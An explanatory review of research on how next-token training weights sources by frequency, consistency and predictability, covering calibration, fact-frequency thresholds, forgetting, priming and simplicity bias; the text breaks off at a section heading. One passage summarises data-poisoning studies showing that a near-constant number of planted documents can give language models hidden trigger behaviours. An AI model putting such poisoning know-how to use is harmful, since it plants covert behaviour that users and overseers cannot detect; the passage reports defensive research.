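# How next-token prediction weights its sources by consistency and predictability

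## What does next-token training reward?

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Very large language models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model. Later stages train it to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly. The pretraining text includes textbooks and encyclopaedias, but also forum arguments, hoaxes and long-outdated pages. Developers filter out duplicates and junk, but nobody labels each statement as true or false.

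Does next-token prediction by itself give some training text more influence than its quantity would suggest? If so, does the extra influence go to true text? Implicit source weighting is any tendency of training to give some sources more influence than their frequency would suggest, without labels or instructions that mark them as more important. A source is whoever or whatever produced a text, such as a newspaper, a forum or a single author.

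### Tokens, probabilities and loss

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the opening "so long and thanks for" as an example. With the vocabulary cut down to four words, the model in the example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A neural network computes a score for each token, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The scores depend on the network's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. Large models have billions or even trillions of them.

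The measure of success is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Over a text of $T$ predictions it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t).$$

If the next word is "all", the loss on that prediction is $-\log_2 0.44$, or about 1.2 bits. If it is "that", the loss is about 3.6 bits. The formula uses only the probability the model gave to the actual next word, so the truth of the sentence and the identity of its author affect the loss only insofar as they help to predict the words.

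After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent makes a small change to each parameter to lower the loss. The gradient pushes the score of the observed token up in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it, and pushes the score of every other token down in proportion to that token's own $p$. When "all" is the observed token in the example, the pushes are +0.56 for "all" and −0.33, −0.15 and −0.08 for the rest. The loss contains no separate penalty for the tokens that did not appear. As *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out, they lose probability only because the probabilities must sum to one.

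### The best predictor copies the proportions

Suppose now that the same context occurs many times in the training data, and that a particular token follows it in a fraction $q$ of cases. The model currently gives that token probability $p$. The token's score gets a push of $1-p$ upwards in a fraction $q$ of cases and a push of $p$ downwards in the others, so the average push is

$$q(1-p)-(1-q)p = q-p.$$

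The pushes cancel only when $p=q$. This is called frequency matching, because the model gives each possible continuation the probability with which it follows that context in the training data. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026), a theoretical study of recommender systems, states the same result for a fixed context, where the loss is lowest when the model's predictions match the histogram of what followed that context.

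The loss can also be read as the length of a code. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) explains this through arithmetic coding, which uses a model's predictions to compress text. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part belonging to the symbol that occurs, divides that part for the next symbol, and so on. In the paper's example, the string "AIXI", the first letter A has probability 0.45 and leaves the interval from 0 to 0.45, and the letter I then narrows it to 0.09–0.36. At the end, the coder writes a binary number that identifies the final interval. Well-predicted text leaves a wide interval, which takes few digits to identify. The code's length is almost exactly $-\log_2$ of the probability the model gave to the whole text. This is the cross-entropy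 loss summed instead of averaged, so lowering the loss shortens the file.

Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the specialised image format PNG. It compressed recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the specialised audio format FLAC.

These figures leave out the size of the model, and so does the loss. Delétang and colleagues report that Llama 2, at 7 billion parameters, shrinks a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but that the compressed text and the parameters together take up about fourteen times as much space as the original. This matters for any argument that training favours the truth because training is compression, compression favours simple accounts, and the truth is simple. Simplicity is usually measured by description length, which is the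 number of bits needed to state a model plus the number needed to encode the data with its help. Training minimises only the second number. A network with room to memorise ten thousand arbitrary falsehoods incurs no loss for the room they occupy, so a preference for simple accounts would have to come from the limits of the network or from the way training proceeds.

### Twenty documents

Take twenty documents that answer the same question in the same format. Ten give answer A, which is correct. The other ten give ten different wrong answers. If the text before the answer is identical in all of them, the ideal model gives A a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05. Other ways of dividing the probability do worse:

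| Probability of A | Probability of each wrong answer | Bits to encode all twenty answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 (all eleven answers equal) | 0.09 | 69.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 53.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 68.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 99.8 |

A model that assigns A a probability of 0.9 is closer to the truth but predicts these documents less well, so training pushes that probability back towards 0.5.

The wrong answers here are a scattered falsehood, meaning errors that take many forms and cannot be predicted from the question. Suppose instead that all ten mistaken documents give the same wrong answer, B, because their writers share one mistaken rule. This is a coherent falsehood, meaning errors that follow one learnable rule or fit together as one account. The ideal model now gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, so the twenty answers take only 20 bits to encode. The coherent error takes far fewer bits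 than the scattered ones, but the model gives A a probability of one half in both cases.

People seldom learn from one another in this way. In *Cognitive culture*, Rendell, Fogarty and colleagues (2011) describe the human analogue of frequency matching, unbiased copying, in which individuals pick up variants at the frequency with which others practise them. They distinguish it from conformist bias, where the chance of adopting a trait rises more than proportionally with the number of people who display it. Jiménez and Mesoudi review two more selective habits: copying people who are good at the task (success bias) and, where skill is hard to judge, copying those to whom others already pay attention (prestige bias). Indiscriminate copying rarely benefits the copier, according to *Social Learning Strategies*, so people have reason to be selective. Someone reading the twenty documents might go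 with the largest group, find out which authors had been right before, or believe the famous one, but the cross-entropy formula has no term for any of these strategies.

### The puzzle

On this account, a model should reproduce whatever people wrote, in proportion to how often they wrote it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) accept in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that large collections of text contain many factual errors and that base models may replicate them. Yet Krestnikov (2026) observes in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one. The training objective does not obviously explain this preference when both answers are equally frequent and look alike.

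A model can seem to "prefer" an answer when it has only copied the proportions in its training data. In the first version of the example, A is ten times as probable as any single wrong answer because the wrong answers split the other half of the probability between them, an effect known as mass splitting. The model would depart from the proportions if it gave A more than half.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested how closely models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters follow the ideal. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, meaning that where confidence was 70%, about 70% of the answers were right. They propose that training should correct miscalibration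 when the correction is simple enough to learn, because doing so lowers the loss. For example, a model that is 70% confident but right 60% of the time could lower its loss by giving slightly less probability to its most probable answers. Reinforcement learning on instructions broke the calibration, and so did letting the model reason step by step before answering.

This supports the general picture, but it is weaker evidence for frequency matching than it looks. The test compares the model's confidence with an answer key. In the example of the twenty documents, a frequency-matching model would name A as its top answer and be right every time, but with only 50% confidence, which counts as bad calibration. Good calibration on quiz questions therefore suggests that the model fits text resembling quiz answers, but it doesn't show what the model does with sources that disagree.

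*The One-Word Census* (2026) offers a cruder comparison. It gave 105 models prompts such as a request to name a vegetable. The most popular answer in each category made up 63% of replies on average, compared with the 12% expected if the models had sampled answers by general word frequency. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. However, a word's overall frequency differs from how often it follows a particular question, so this result rules out only a very simple kind of frequency copying.

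### Where a departure can enter

The proportions can change after training, when a program chooses a token from the model's probabilities. Drawing at random according to those probabilities reproduces the proportions, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Most systems use something in between. The usual control is temperature, which Jurafsky and Martin describe. The program divides the scores by a number $\tau$ before applying softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling. At $\tau=0.5$, the probability of answer A in the scattered case rises from 0.5 to 0.91. When the only alternative is the single wrong answer B, A stays at 0.5 whatever the temperature.

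In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that if every source is equally likely to supply the answer to any given question, the model with the lowest loss is the plain average of its sources and cannot outperform the best of them. Sampling at low temperature turns that average into something like a majority vote, which can outperform the best source. They trained one 50-million-parameter chess model on games between players rated up to 1000 and another on games between players rated up to 1300. At a temperature of 0.001, both played at around 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating, which they attribute to less diversity in its data. Voting removes mistakes that differ from player to player, but not those that most players share.

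Another opening is inference about the author. The twenty documents had identical text before the answer, and real documents almost never do. Say that nine of the ten correct documents have footnotes, and only one of the ten mistaken ones does. Then nine in ten of the footnoted documents give A, and the ideal model gives A 0.9 after a footnoted passage and 0.1 after one without. Every prediction still matches a frequency; the frequencies just depend on more of the context. In general,

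$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{context})=\sum_{s}p(s\mid\text{context})\,p(\text{answer}\mid s,\text{context}),$$

where $s$ runs over the sources that could have written the text. A model need not keep every author apart to do this. It can represent a persona, a cluster of sources that share features of style and belief, and imitate it as one kind of author. This sort of weighting is compatible with the lowest possible loss, and it can favour falsehood as readily as truth, depending on whom the context resembles.

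*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) lists three conditions for predictions to converge on the true proportions: enough data, a sufficiently expressive network and effective optimisation. Actual training only partly meets these conditions, so a real model can differ from the ideal one. Kalai and colleagues note that an exact match would require a prohibitive amount of data, and many facts appear in the training text only once. A network that stops training early or lacks capacity will fit some of its data better than the rest. Simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to find simple functions before or instead of complex ones, suggests that it will fit the regular data best. Scattered errors would then be at a disadvantage against correct answers that follow a rule, but coherent falsehoods would not, because they follow a rule too.

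The last possibility, unlike the earlier ones, is that a text's source affects how it changes the model's parameters. The change depends on the current state of the network, which earlier training shaped. If texts with a certain mark have usually agreed with the rest of the data, ordinary training might leave the network in a state where later texts with that mark change its answers to related questions more than other texts do. This change in how strongly a model absorbs later texts of a given kind is called implicit meta-learning. Of the possibilities discussed, it is the closest to how a human reader decides whom to believe, although training rewards only better prediction of the next token.

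## Does a model learn text in proportion to how often it appears?

The ideal predictor described above depends only on proportions. If every document that gives Dante's birthplace names Florence, the predictor assigns Florence a probability of 1, whether there is one such document or a million. In real models, however, the number of times a fact appears has a large effect on whether the model can recall it, even when no other text contradicts it.

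### Common facts and rare ones

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when roughly ten documents mentioned the pair, and more than 55% when roughly 10,000 did. Accuracy therefore little more than doubled with a thousandfold increase in documents.

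Human annotators who were given the text they needed did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many documents, which suggests that the link between document count and accuracy is causal. The counts are rough, since only a third of a hand-checked sample of 300 documents contained enough information to answer the question.

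Newer work mostly agrees. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that frequent facts are easier to recall across languages, and that this correlation appears early in pretraining and then strengthens. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts a model gained and lost during each stretch of training and found a looser relationship with frequency. The model forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared more than a thousand times in a stretch, and learned 8% of those that appeared one to ten times.

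Frequency also affects how often a model gives a memorised answer when the prompt contradicts it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested this, for example by putting London into a fact about Poland. The more common the subject of the fact was in the training data, the more likely the models were to give the memorised answer.

### What one exposure does

Repetition matters largely because models forget. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model with 1 or 7 billion parameters, and mixed invented passages into the normal data. One passage described the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, while others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or in paraphrase.

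The log-probability of the invented facts jumped after each exposure and then sank as training moved on to other text. If $R(t)$ is the fraction of the gain that remains $t$ steps after its peak, the decline roughly followed

$$R(t_2)-R(t_1)\approx -a\,\log\frac{t_2}{t_1},$$

so forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. In the 7-billion-parameter model, partway through pretraining, the rate $a$ was 0.25 for passages repeated word for word and 0.21 for paraphrased ones. Exact repetition produced a larger gain at each exposure but lost it sooner, and by the end of the experiment the two methods were about level.

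Chang and colleagues infer that there is a learnability threshold. If a model usually loses the gain from one mention of a fact before it sees the next, the gains never accumulate, however long training continues. They extrapolated this threshold from the forgetting curves, so its exact location is uncertain. The larger model gained more per exposure than the smaller one, but later checkpoints gained no more than earlier ones.

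The text that comes between exposures matters too. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model one fact, followed by ten others. The model then answered questions about the first fact correctly 8–9% of the time when the later facts came as repeated statements, and 44–48% of the time when they came as varied examples. How the first fact was taught made little difference.

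The state of the network also affects how much it gets out of a text. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a model with 44 million parameters on invented biographies and found three phases:

1. The model learned general statistics, such as how common each university was.
2. Its performance stalled at the best level possible without knowing anything about particular people.
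3. It began to associate names with the right attributes.

During the plateau, the network was developing attention patterns that move information from a person's name to the point where the model predicts the attribute. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared.

The plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. It was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, because the network could develop its recall mechanism on the frequent people and then use it for everyone. But the network then took longer to learn about the rare people. How much a model learns from a biography therefore depends partly on how often other people's biographies appear.

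Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite work in which models memorised text most readily about 10–20% of the way through training, even though they had more unused capacity earlier. They conclude that memorisation depends on more than repetition and recency. Predicting which sequences a large model will memorise, without training it in full, remains an open problem.

### Sources too small to learn from

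Learning is not always proportional to frequency, because a model can learn almost nothing from a source until the source's share of the training data passes a threshold, and then learn much more from a small increase. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* by mixing invented biographies with ordinary web text in varying proportions. With 320,000 people and a model of 70 million parameters, accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero until they made up more than a quarter of the data, and rose steadily only above 30%. With 1.28 million people and a model of 410 million parameters, accuracy was near zero at a share of 30% and reached 80% at a share of 40%. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed similar jumps.

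More training barely helped. At a share of 20%, the smallest of these models was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing.

Gu and colleagues explain this through capacity. A network has limited room, and the loss is lowest when it uses that room where it saves the most bits. Storing one bit about a fact that appears with frequency $f$ reduces the average loss by about $f$. The same room could go towards better prediction of web text. If the loss on web text falls with model size $M$ as $A M^{-\alpha}$, plus a constant, then one more unit of room saves $\alpha A M^{-\alpha-1}$. The fact is worth storing only if

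$$f > \alpha A M^{-\alpha-1}.$$

Below this threshold, the network makes the best use of its capacity by not learning the fact. The theory predicted that the threshold would fall as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.28. The measured exponent was 1.15, which means that doubling a model's size reduces the frequency needed to learn a fact by slightly more than half.

Because a network's size is limited, it is less likely to learn arbitrary facts unless they appear often, as each one helps with only a few predictions.

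Removing part of a good source can help a model learn more from it. A 410-million-parameter model had learned almost none of the biographies in its training data. Keeping only 56% of them raised its accuracy to about 40%, measured over the whole original set, because each remaining biography appeared more often. Keeping 62.5% left accuracy near zero. A careful reference work that states a million facts once each could therefore have less influence than its size suggests, while a rumour repeated on a thousand websites easily passes the threshold. Gu and colleagues expect the jump to be clearer for individual facts than for a whole source such as Wikipedia, because real sources mix easy and hard material.

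### Does the number of documents matter, or their share?

Research on data poisoning, however, suggests that what a model learns from a text doesn't always depend on the text's share of the training data. In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents in that data to give the model a hidden behaviour. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The attack needed nearly the same number of planted documents each time, so a far smaller share was enough in the largest datasets.

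Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, found that a text's share of the training data affects how well a model memorises it. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the data. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, which makes this better causal evidence than document counts in existing data. Models trained on the smaller dataset memorised the inserted texts better for the same number of copies. Models could also forget inserted text that stopped appearing partway through training.

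The two results may be compatible. Wei and colleagues compared models of the same size trained on different amounts of data, whereas in the poisoning experiments the larger models generally had more data. Gu and colleagues found that the frequency at which a fact must appear to be learned falls slightly faster than $1/M$. If the amount of data grows in proportion to $M$, the required number of appearances stays nearly constant. This is only a conjecture, since Gu and colleagues studied biographies and not hidden behaviours.

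The poisoning result doesn't show that a fixed number of documents can overturn a well-known fact. A hidden behaviour usually depends on a trigger that rarely appears in ordinary text, so little other training data pushes the model towards a different prediction. A false claim about Dante's birthplace would have to compete with every document that says he was born in Florence.

### Surprising text spreads further

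Two texts can appear equally often and still change a model by different amounts. In *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) tested 1,320 short texts, each containing one of twelve keywords, by inserting one text at a time into 20–40 consecutive small batches of further training. One text made strange claims about hurricanes and then stated that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model was more likely to describe sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion, a spillover the researchers call priming.

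The best predictor of priming was the probability that the model gave the keyword before it learned the text. Priming was substantial when that probability was below about 0.001 and slight when it was higher. The pattern appeared in the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama model families, and three exposures were enough to produce it. Sun and colleagues then rewrote 48 of the texts that caused the most priming, adding intermediate steps that made the keyword less surprising. This reduced priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in the other two, and the models still learned the original texts.

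The gradient formula from the previous section doesn't explain this on its own. The upward push on the observed token is $1-p$, which is 0.9 when $p$ is 0.1 and 0.999 when $p$ is 0.001, so a single push is hardly any larger for the surprising word. A surprising word does need a greater total change to become probable, but priming rose along with memorisation only in PaLM 2, not in Gemma or Llama. Sun and colleagues say they don't yet know the mechanism.

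This effect could strengthen either true or false claims. A model that has learned the truth will often assign low probability to a false claim, but a correction of a common mistake will often be improbable too. A model can also be primed by a claim without accepting it. If it calls sand vermilion, it has become more likely to use that word, but it may not have accepted any claim about joy.

### Facts that change

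Facts that change over time offer a natural experiment, because genuine documents support both the old answer and the new one, and those supporting the old answer have often had longer to accumulate. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested four base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 8,746 changes of office-holder, including heads of government, chief executives and sports coaches. Each model gave the former holder a higher probability than the current one in 53–54% of cases.

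That figure is hard to interpret because a model that knew neither name would also score around 50%. Hossain and colleagues therefore excluded cases in which a model gave the new name very low probability even when the question included a date. In 4–10% of the remaining cases, there was a clear conflict: the model favored the old name by default, although it had evidently learned the new one. Adding a date to the question recovered the new name in 61–81% of these conflicts.

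Other studies find a similar lag. *Set the Clock* (2024) tested models on 20,000 questions whose answers change over time. It found that models such as Llama 2, with training data up to 2022, mostly gave answers from earlier years, such as 2019. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models with up to 70 billion parameters did worse on French trivia about recent decades than on historical or timeless questions. One explanation the paper offers is that encyclopaedias and educational materials repeat older facts more often.

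None of these three studies counted how often the old and new answers appeared in the training data, so frequency is a plausible explanation but not an established one. Krestnikov's synthetic datasets do control how often true and false answers appear. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) compared models with counts on a simpler question. They gave OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters the opening "In [year] there" and looked for the first year for which the present or future tense was more likely than the past. After the first stage of pretraining, the switch came at 2021 in the smaller model and 2022 in the larger one, while counts of the same phrase in the data put it at 2020. After a second stage on different data, the switch came at 2023 in the smaller model and 2024 in the larger one, and the counts put it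 at 2024.

When the prompts called directly for the current year, the same base models gave average answers between 2011 and 2016. A model's answer about the present therefore depends heavily on the wording of the prompt, as expected if the model matches frequencies separately in each context.

The order of the texts also affects what a model learns, so frequency can't be the whole explanation. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) trained models with 110 to 682 million parameters on invented biographies in which people changed jobs between 2000 and 2024. Each person appeared 1,000 times. Models trained on the records in chronological order did well on the most recent period and poorly on earlier ones, while models trained on the same records in shuffled order did reasonably well on every period.

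Zhao and Zhu's explanation is that in chronological training, nearby records of a person usually give the same employer, so the year gives the model almost no help in predicting it. When the records are shuffled, conflicting employers appear close together, and the model can lower its loss by using the year to tell them apart. The same reasoning should apply to any cue that separates conflicting texts, including signs of who wrote them.

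## Why does gradient descent learn regular patterns first?

How quickly a network learns a text depends partly on what the text has in common with the rest of the data. If one change to the parameters improves the predictions on many texts, gradient descent makes that change quickly. Texts that each need their own change take longer to learn. This is one source of simplicity bias, and it gives regular content an advantage that doesn't appear in the loss formula.

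### Pushes that add up and pushes that cancel

A single document pushes its answer up by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that answer, and pushes every other answer down by that other answer's probability, so documents with surprising answers push hardest. But gradient descent adds up the pushes from a batch of documents, and pushes in opposite directions cancel.

In the earlier example of twenty documents, ten give the correct answer A and the other ten each give a different wrong answer. Suppose the model starts by giving all eleven answers the same probability, 1/11 or about 0.09. The ten correct documents each push A up by 0.91 and the other ten each push it down by 0.09, for a total of +8.18. Each wrong answer gets +0.91 from the one document that gives it and −0.09 from each of the other nineteen, for a total of −0.82. All ten wrong answers therefore lose probability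 at the first step, even though a document supports each one. If the ten mistaken documents all give B instead, A and B both get +8.18.

These pushes shrink as the predictions improve. They reach zero once A has a probability of 0.5 and each scattered wrong answer has 0.05, so with a single question, cancellation affects only the route to frequency matching. It matters more when the documents contain many different questions, because the network uses the same parameters to answer all of them. The total push on a parameter $\theta$ is

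$$\sum_i\sum_k (y_{ik}-p_{ik})\,\frac{\partial z_{ik}}{\partial\theta},$$

where $y_{ik}$ is 1 if document $i$ gives answer $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, $p_{ik}$ is the model's probability for that answer, and the last factor is how much the answer's score, $z_{ik}$, changes when $\theta$ changes slightly.

If a thousand documents each give the correct answer to a different addition problem, they all push the parameters that handle carrying in the same direction. If the answers are random errors, they push those parameters in random directions. A thousand equal pushes add up to a thousand times one push in the first case, but only about 32 times (the square root of a thousand) in the second. The network can still learn the random answers, but it has to make a separate change for each. A thousand documents that all carry wrongly in the same way would push together as strongly as the correct ones.

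Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that this agreement explains why networks with enough room to memorise their data still learn general patterns. Suppose a network can fit example $a$ in two equally good ways, one of which also helps with example $b$, and that the same holds for $b$. The two gradients add up to

$$g = g_{a\text{ only}}+2\,g_{\text{shared}}+g_{b\text{ only}},$$

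so the network moves twice as far in the shared direction. With $m$ examples, a small step lowers the loss in proportion to the squared length of the summed gradient. That squared length is about $m$ times the value for a single example if the gradients are unrelated, and $m^2$ times if they are identical.

Gradient directions that many examples share are also more stable, because leaving out any one example barely changes them. A direction that only one example supports can disappear if that example is left out. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) develops this point into a general theory that models do well on new data when they don't depend much on any single training example. Gradient agreement between a source's statements and later questions about them may also explain implicit meta-learning.

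### Networks fit the noise last

Chatterjee tested the idea on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, using a small network with one hidden layer. He shuffled the labels of a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the images. The network eventually fitted every label, including the wrong ones, but it learned the correctly labelled images faster. With a quarter or half of the labels shuffled, the correctly labelled images accounted for most of the improvement early in training, and the wrongly labelled images accounted for most of it later.

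The direct evidence from gradients is weaker. Chatterjee estimated the gradients from 600 of the network's weights, and describes the early difference between the average correct and incorrect example as somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) reports that Chatterjee and Zielinski later found that the connection between gradient agreement and generalisation "is complicated".

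The learning order was already known. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found that small networks trained on MNIST and the photo collection CIFAR-10 learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise noise. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added randomly labelled images to correctly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a small convolutional network recognised 91% of test digits.

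This result is less impressive than it sounds because the test counts only the network's top answer. About ten of every 100 random labels are right by chance. Adding the one true label gives the correct digit about 11 labels in every 101, while each wrong digit has about 10. A network that split its probability mass in these proportions would give the correct digit a probability of only 0.109, compared with 0.099 for each wrong one, and still score 100%. The network has to detect only this small lead, which it can do because the random labels roughly cancel within each batch. Larger batches made it more tolerant of noise, as we would expect if the random labels cancel.

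Networks tolerate less label noise when the errors agree with one another. Rolnick and colleagues added 20 noisy labels per correct one and gradually concentrated them on particular wrong digits. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a matching result for evenly spread errors. With $K$ possible labels and enough data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as the probability of a wrong label is below $(K-1)/K$, the point at which the correct label stops being the most common one. This limit is 90% for ten digits but only 50% for a yes-or-no question, where all errors agree.

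Scattered errors still increase the number of correct examples the network needs to find the pattern. In experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, reaching 90% accuracy on MNIST took about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten noisy ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty.

Chatterjee's network was trained on each image about 170 times, which gave it plenty of time to memorise the wrong labels. Large language models see most of their training text roughly once, and Chang and colleagues found that the gain from a single exposure soon fades. Language models may therefore never memorise an isolated error on the web the way small image networks eventually memorise noise. This argument doesn't apply to an error that thousands of pages repeat, because the model sees it many times.

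### Simple statistics first

Networks also learn some properties of their data before others. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt trained an 18-layer image network on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and an identical one on artificial images. The artificial images preserved only the average of each class and the correlations between pairs of pixel values. For about the first 50 training steps, the two networks were equally accurate on real photographs. When the artificial images were more realistic, the networks remained equally accurate for about 1,000 or 2,000 steps. This suggests that the network trained on real photographs relied on simple statistics at first and used finer structure only later.

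Language models follow a similar order. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested versions of the Pythia models (14 million to 12 billion parameters) saved during training. The test text was nonsense that reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens or of adjacent pairs. The models became good at predicting both kinds within the first few hundred steps, and reached their best score on the single-token text first. They then got worse at both until about step 1,000, as they began to rely on more complex patterns. Later they improved again, probably because they had learned to infer a passage's statistics from its earlier tokens.

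Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, extended the test to relations among larger groups of tokens. They generated imitations of simple children's stories, preserving relations among at most 3, 9 or 33 tokens. The crudest imitation contains sentences such as "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". A two-layer model trained on the real stories stopped improving on the cruder imitations within 500 steps, but kept improving on the more faithful ones throughout training.

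This order doesn't directly favour truth. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" contains only ordinary word pairs, and it is false because of how the words relate across the sentence. Very early in training, typical-sounding text should therefore be easy for a model to predict, whether or not it is true.

Regularity also helps when the network has to learn what words mean. *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2023) uses ten artificial languages that groups of people developed in an earlier communication experiment. Each language has 23 labels for shapes moving in various directions. In a regular language, related scenes get related labels, such as "fest-ii" and "fest-ui". In an irregular one, the same shape might be "kuim" when it moves one way and "goom" when it moves another.

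Galke and colleagues trained 1,000 small recurrent networks, 100 on each of ten languages. The networks learned the regular languages better, but this advantage shrank with practice, and by round 60 of 100 they could reproduce all ten languages fairly accurately. But when the networks had to name new scenes, the advantage of regular languages grew over time. Networks trained on the same regular language also tended to invent the same labels, while those trained on the same irregular language often invented different ones. GPT-3.5 also showed an advantage for regular languages when naming new scenes, although it learned them from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters.

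The irregular labels in this experiment weren't wrong, so it shows that irregularity alone hinders learning. It also suggests that the effect of regularity lasts longest on questions the network hasn't seen, because a large enough network can eventually memorise exceptions but learns little from them that helps with new questions. Some theories of language evolution hold that human languages became regular through this kind of advantage, as each generation learned from the one before.

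### The price of a rule

Description length offers a way to predict when a network will move from a simple pattern to a more complex one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that a trained network behaves as if it had chosen the model with the lowest total cost,

$$\text{total cost}=L(\text{model})+N\times(\text{excess bits per example}).$$

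Here $L$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model, $N$ is the number of training examples, and the excess bits are those beyond what a perfect predictor would need. The loss has no term for $L$, so this is a hypothesis about how networks behave and not a description of what training minimises.

Suppose a rough rule takes 100 bits to state and wastes half a bit on each example, while an exact rule takes 600 bits to state and wastes none. With 200 examples, the rough rule takes 200 bits in total and the exact rule takes 600. With 1,000 examples, both take 600 bits. With 5,000, the rough rule takes 2,600 bits and the exact rule still takes 600. On this account, the network should use the rough rule when it has fewer than 1,000 examples and the exact rule when it has more.

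By the same arithmetic, coherent falsehoods take fewer bits to encode than scattered ones. Recording which of ten wrong answers a document gives takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, so a list of 10,000 unrelated errors takes about 33,000 bits. If each error occurs only once, storing the list saves no more bits in prediction than the list takes up. A false rule might take 600 bits to state, whether it accounts for a thousand errors or a million.

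Marty and colleagues tested the theory with a small network trained to classify whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. In one version, the digits were red or green, and their colour matched the correct answer 75% of the time. Colour was easier to learn than shape, but only shape always indicated the correct answer. The network relied on colour when it had few training images and on shape when it had many.

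Another version is closer to the problem of unreliable sources. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could predict at most 85% of them. They also split the images into two groups, with colour meaning the opposite in each. A strip of pixels along one edge showed which group an image belonged to, but the network had to memorise 50 different strips per group to use it. A network that did so could combine strip and colour to predict every label, including the wrong ones. The network relied mainly on shape, the true rule, when it had a moderate amount of data, but switched to the strips and colours when it had more. If the strip is like a publisher's house style, this is like a model learning to reproduce each publisher's mistakes when it has more data.

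To estimate $L$ for each feature, Marty and colleagues measured how much data a network needed before its predictions stopped improving. A "simple" feature is therefore one that networks learn from little data. This definition isn't circular, because they measured each feature separately, in data where nothing else was informative, and then used those measurements to predict which feature the network would use when all were present. Across many variants of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, real networks switched gradually, and the theory so far covers only features that don't overlap. The network had just two hidden layers, so the exact numbers provide little evidence about language models.

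### The bias depends on the optimiser

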